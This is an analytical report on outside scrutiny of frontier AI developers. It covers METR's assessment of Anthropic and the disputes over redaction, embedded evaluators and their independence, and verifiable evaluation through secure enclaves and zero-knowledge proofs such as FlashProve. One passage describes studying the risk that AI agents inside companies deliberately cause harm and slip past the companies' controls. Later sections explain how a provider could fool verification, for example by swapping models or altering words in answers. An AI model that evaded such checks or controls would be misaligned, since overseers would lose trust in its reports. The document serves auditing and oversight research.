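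Anthropic answered on the day of the deadline and refused. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. The only reason she gave for the redactions was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

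Byrne replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne 2026). He accepted that Anthropic might have a case against publication but pointed out that it could still show the report to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

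His second request is harder to refuse than the first, because a rival would gain nothing from a document that only the committee reads, unless it leaked. Harvard gave Krewski's team the Six Cities records on a similar basis, but that team could recalculate the results, while members of Parliament would need expert help to judge whether METR had read the evidence correctly. A confidential copy would be more useful if the committee could also appoint a few specialists to study it.

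The committee can formally order people to produce documents, but the House of Commons has few practical means of enforcing such an order against a company based abroad. Nine days before the first letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation. Congress has a stronger power, the subpoena. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, though he would rather have a redacted assessment than none.

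### The spring exercise with four developers

METR had tried a broader assessment earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside an AI company might deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

The evaluators considered what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether the companies' controls would give them an opportunity. The four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, and showed it non-public evidence about how they control their agents. METR separately surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work.

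METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control over it. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise.

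The contrast with November probably reflects the subject more than Anthropic's attitude. A company can often describe how it supervises its agents without helping a competitor build a better model, but it can hardly explain how its research became twice as fast without revealing something about that research. If that is right, redactions will be heaviest on the questions outsiders most need to check, whichever company is involved.

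METR also ran tests on internal models itself in the spring, which it did not do in the autumn. In the autumn it had deeper access to Anthropic's data but was less able to produce its own numbers.

### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, about a month after METR began its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported giving evaluators this kind of access. The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar calls.

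Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed the calls and set out five conditions. Some signatories run testing organisations that companies might hire, so they stand to gain from the idea, but they also know best how an evaluation can go wrong. METR's autumn assessment, which had started before the letter, would have met only some of the conditions.

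| Condition in the letter | METR's assessment of August to October |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest | METR took no payment, controlled its methods and conclusions, and disclosed a conflict |
| Several organisations take part, and readers learn where they disagree | METR worked alone on this question, but said that its team was divided |
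| Companies may redact only to protect certain critical interests, and must finish redacting within a set time | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Evaluators are protected from retaliation over unflattering findings | METR thought that criticising redactions could cost it access |
| Access equals that of senior employees who do similar work | Broad access to data, but no unreleased models to try, and Anthropic could decline requests |

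Under the letter's terms, Anthropic could still have withheld much of the evidence it removed, because the letter's list of critical interests includes intellectual property. The letter also asks for a time limit on redaction, which would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely but would still let it keep the removed material secret.

### Anthropic's October terms

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the unpublished information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

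Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms outside the announcement. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication, which it still held when METR reviewed the staff survey. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides define in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

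These terms are better for outsiders than those of the November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. The November assessment may have used the older terms simply because METR started work on it in August, before Anthropic announced the new ones. It is unclear how much the narrower categories would have helped. A company could try to treat an estimate of algorithmic progress as a detail of model architecture, though it is not obviously one.

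Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. It pays Accenture for the evaluation. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026)). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is not enough and that expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). METR had plenty of access and expertise when it made its November estimate, but no outsider can repeat it.

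### Is METR independent enough?

Four days after Amodei's essay, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

Gyges bases the first charge on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside. METR's team for the November assessment also included someone who had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

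METR has some financial independence from the companies it evaluates, because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from them. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs Anthropic's cooperation, since an evaluator of frontier companies can do little of its work if they stop giving it access. By November, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year.

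One can reply to Gyges that METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's account of its own research while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is some evidence of METR's independence, but less than it seems, because investors may well have welcomed the news that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, and Amodei had been saying for weeks that AI was speeding up AI research. A finding that embarrassed the company and threatened its revenue would be a better test.

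The complaint about staffing is also partly right. Two and a half people were enough for METR to study one question in eleven weeks, but they could not also have monitored incidents, training and safety commitments across the company, which is the job Amodei described. Six people with permanent access could do more of that job, but not all of it.

Gyges's third charge is the hardest to answer. Amodei and Anthropic both compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end its agreement with METR, and it did cancel the check on how it divides its computing power. Such a decision has a downside for Anthropic, because METR can tell the public about it, as it did in this case. Only a law can take the choice away from Anthropic, and the EU's power to test models belongs to officials,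 not to nonprofits like METR.

The assessment is still useful despite these limits. Without it, outsiders would have had only the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" and no way to learn that the company's private estimate was almost exactly 2. But the limits are a reason to want a second organisation to study the same data and make its own estimate. The public could then compare the two results without seeing the redacted material. Yale arranged this kind of comparison with Medtronic's trial data.

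### Grading the strength of an audit

Readers could also judge such work more easily if evaluators described its depth in a standard way. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors check a company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

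METR's assessment does not fit neatly anywhere on this scale. It went deeper into a company's private data than most audits, but it lasted eleven weeks, addressed one question and relied on records that Anthropic supplied. It was therefore far below the top level, where the auditors would have to check for themselves whether the records were complete. Readers could have seen that at a glance from a grade, but they could not have used the grade to judge whether 1.9 was the right number.

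## Proving a test result without revealing the model or the test

METR could study Anthropic's private data because Anthropic gave it access, and readers then had to trust METR's account of what it saw. Many tests cannot get even that access, because each side has a secret to protect. A developer does not want to send its weights to an evaluator, since anyone who copies them has the product. An evaluator with private test questions does not want to send them to the developer, even through an ordinary account, because the developer could train its next model on them. Google DeepMind (2026) warns that test results are less trustworthy if the model has already seen the questions. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without handing them over. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, one side had to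 risk exposing its secret in every earlier evaluation.

Two techniques can prove a test result without revealing the model or the test. One runs the test inside sealed hardware, and the other attaches a mathematical proof to each of the model's answers.

### A test inside sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. It also has access to a secret key from the manufacturer, which it uses to sign statements about the software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to test a model this way:

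1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates new encryption keys. It signs a statement that contains its public key and a hash of the software (a short fingerprint that changes if the software does).
2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions and grading code, so that only the enclave can unlock them.
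4. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
5. It signs a second statement, which ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading code, and publishes it in a public log.

The second statement proves that a particular model file got a particular score on a fixed set of questions, but not that the grading was right. A grader that misclassifies tactful redirections as compliance, as OpenAI's did with Claude, would produce a signed but wrong score. If only the overall result leaves the enclave, nobody can reanalyse the answers to find the mistake.

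Both sides also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so readers can choose which signature to trust. But a flaw in any one of these enclaves could then leak the weights and the questions.

Their prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests.

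| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7, but by the paper's prices that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and the enclave itself roughly doubles the price.

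The lower MMLU score may be a bigger problem than the cost. Compressing the model was one reason for the lower score, so a signed score can understate what the full model knows. On a test of weapons knowledge, that error would make the model seem safer than it is. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave can compress the model and certify that the smaller version came from the full one, but this does not show how much ability the model lost.

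### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, puts the slowdown at less than 5% and describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. The trial put no secrets at risk, because GPT-2, a small and long-outdated public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions.

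A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computation. Approval would probably take much longer with a valuable model, because the developer would have to make sure the code could not leak the weights. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

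Developing the software has cost far more than running it. The foundation Good Ventures lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 for OpenMined's work on testing frontier models in enclaves. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, also has a project with OpenMined on private evaluations.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on an H100 in Google's cloud. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the project's technical report, describes two evaluations. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, used private questions from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

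This is a real advance on the GPT-2 trial, but Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and "frontier-class" overstates its capability. Prompts about harmful content are also much easier to run in an enclave than AISI's simulated hacking attacks, which need a whole network. The enclave was in Google's cloud, so the company under test controlled the building and the machines around it. The encryption is supposed to make this harmless, but the evaluators had to trust that it would hold against someone with physical access.

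The secrecy also means that Google cannot read the answers, so if it gets a bad score, it has to trust the evaluators' grading, whereas usually outsiders have to trust the developer.

### How a proof can replace trust in the chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it, such as a model's weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed producing such proofs for a model's answers to a whole benchmark, so that a reader could confirm the score of a secret model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the person who made it.)

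Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C. The checker can choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying A by B the standard way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The check takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail it. For this simple check, the checker must know A and B. A zero-knowledge system adds cryptography that hides them, which makes the provider's work much slower. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model.

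### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes one set of weights without revealing them. After the model replies, a GPU produces a proof that the committed weights generated the reply. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

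The trial used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, so it did not put a secret model at risk. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give the main figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token |
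| Hardware for proving | One H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory |
| Commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, then good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check each proof | 17 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
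| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds when run in batches.

That is fast enough for a short refusal test. Take the invented developer's 200 prompts, and suppose that each prompt and its answer fill all 1,024 tokens. Proving them would take

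200 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 1,860 seconds,

or 31 minutes, after the 39-minute commitment. At an assumed $3 an hour for the GPU, the whole job would cost about $3.50. The proofs would come to 3.8 GB, and an outsider could check them in under an hour. But 1,024 tokens are far too few for a reasoning model that thinks at length, or for an agent that works for hours.

The customer has to trust the software that checks the proofs, but not a chip manufacturer. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights hidden. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. No formal proof covers the program that generates the proofs. A bug in that program might reveal something about the weights, but it could not make a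 correct checker accept a false claim.

Such leaks can add up. *Sable* (2026) presents a competing system without zero knowledge and estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. The system is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve keeps the developer's model secret but not the evaluator's questions, because the provider has to see a prompt to run the model on it. An enclave can protect both, so for people who trust the hardware, it is the better choice for secret tests.

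### A dispute over what FlashProve proves

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that FlashProve checks a stand-in for the model customers use, because its proofs cover a version that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial systems use decimals and round them constantly. The two versions can diverge over a long answer or choose differently between two almost equally likely words, and an honest provider would then be unable to prove its reply.

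Song is promoting a rival system, but the objection is reasonable. FlashProve-Next works with the normal commercial software and checks a random sample of its calculations, with an allowance for rounding. By default, it is designed to catch a provider who gets at least half of the computation wrong. The chance that 105 random samples would all miss such a fault is 0.5¹⁰⁵. Even if a dishonest provider could make 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be at most

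2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or about one in two trillion.

This works well against a company that secretly switches to a cheaper model, since that makes all the computation wrong. It is less suitable for safety tests, because at the default setting a provider could replace almost half the words in every answer without failing the check, and a few words can turn compliance into a refusal. Song excludes such small changes from the system's guarantees. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. The prototype is also far behind FlashProve in scale. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

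### What a verified score leaves open

Neither method can improve a bad test. If Anthropic ran its DNA-design test in an enclave, the signed score would contain the same grading errors. A signed record can show which prompts and tools were used and how many attempts were made, but it cannot rule out that better prompts would have produced a higher score.

Schnabl and colleagues' public log would expose a developer that published only its best run, if the enclave recorded every run automatically. But the developer could still practise on its own computers first.

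A verified score may also belong to a different model from the one the public uses. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, complains that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they are using. To let them confirm this, the provider must also prove which model produced its everyday replies. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers also use the model through an enclave, which signs each reply together with the audit result. With FlashProve, customers could check that their replies came from the same committed weights as the test answers.

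Proving every reply would multiply a provider's GPU bill by more than 70, but random checks might be enough, because FlashProve can produce its proofs after the replies are sent. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the bill. If the provider secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone other than the provider would have to choose which replies to check, and only after the provider had sent them. If Song is right about rounding, some replies from the correct model would also fail, so one failure would not prove cheating. Proving every reply may become affordable, since *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

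A proof about the weights would not cover the filters around the model. Song leaves these external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next, though a provider could commit to them separately. If the provider didn't, every reply could come with a valid proof even while the filters were switched off. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its human feedback platforms for almost a year.
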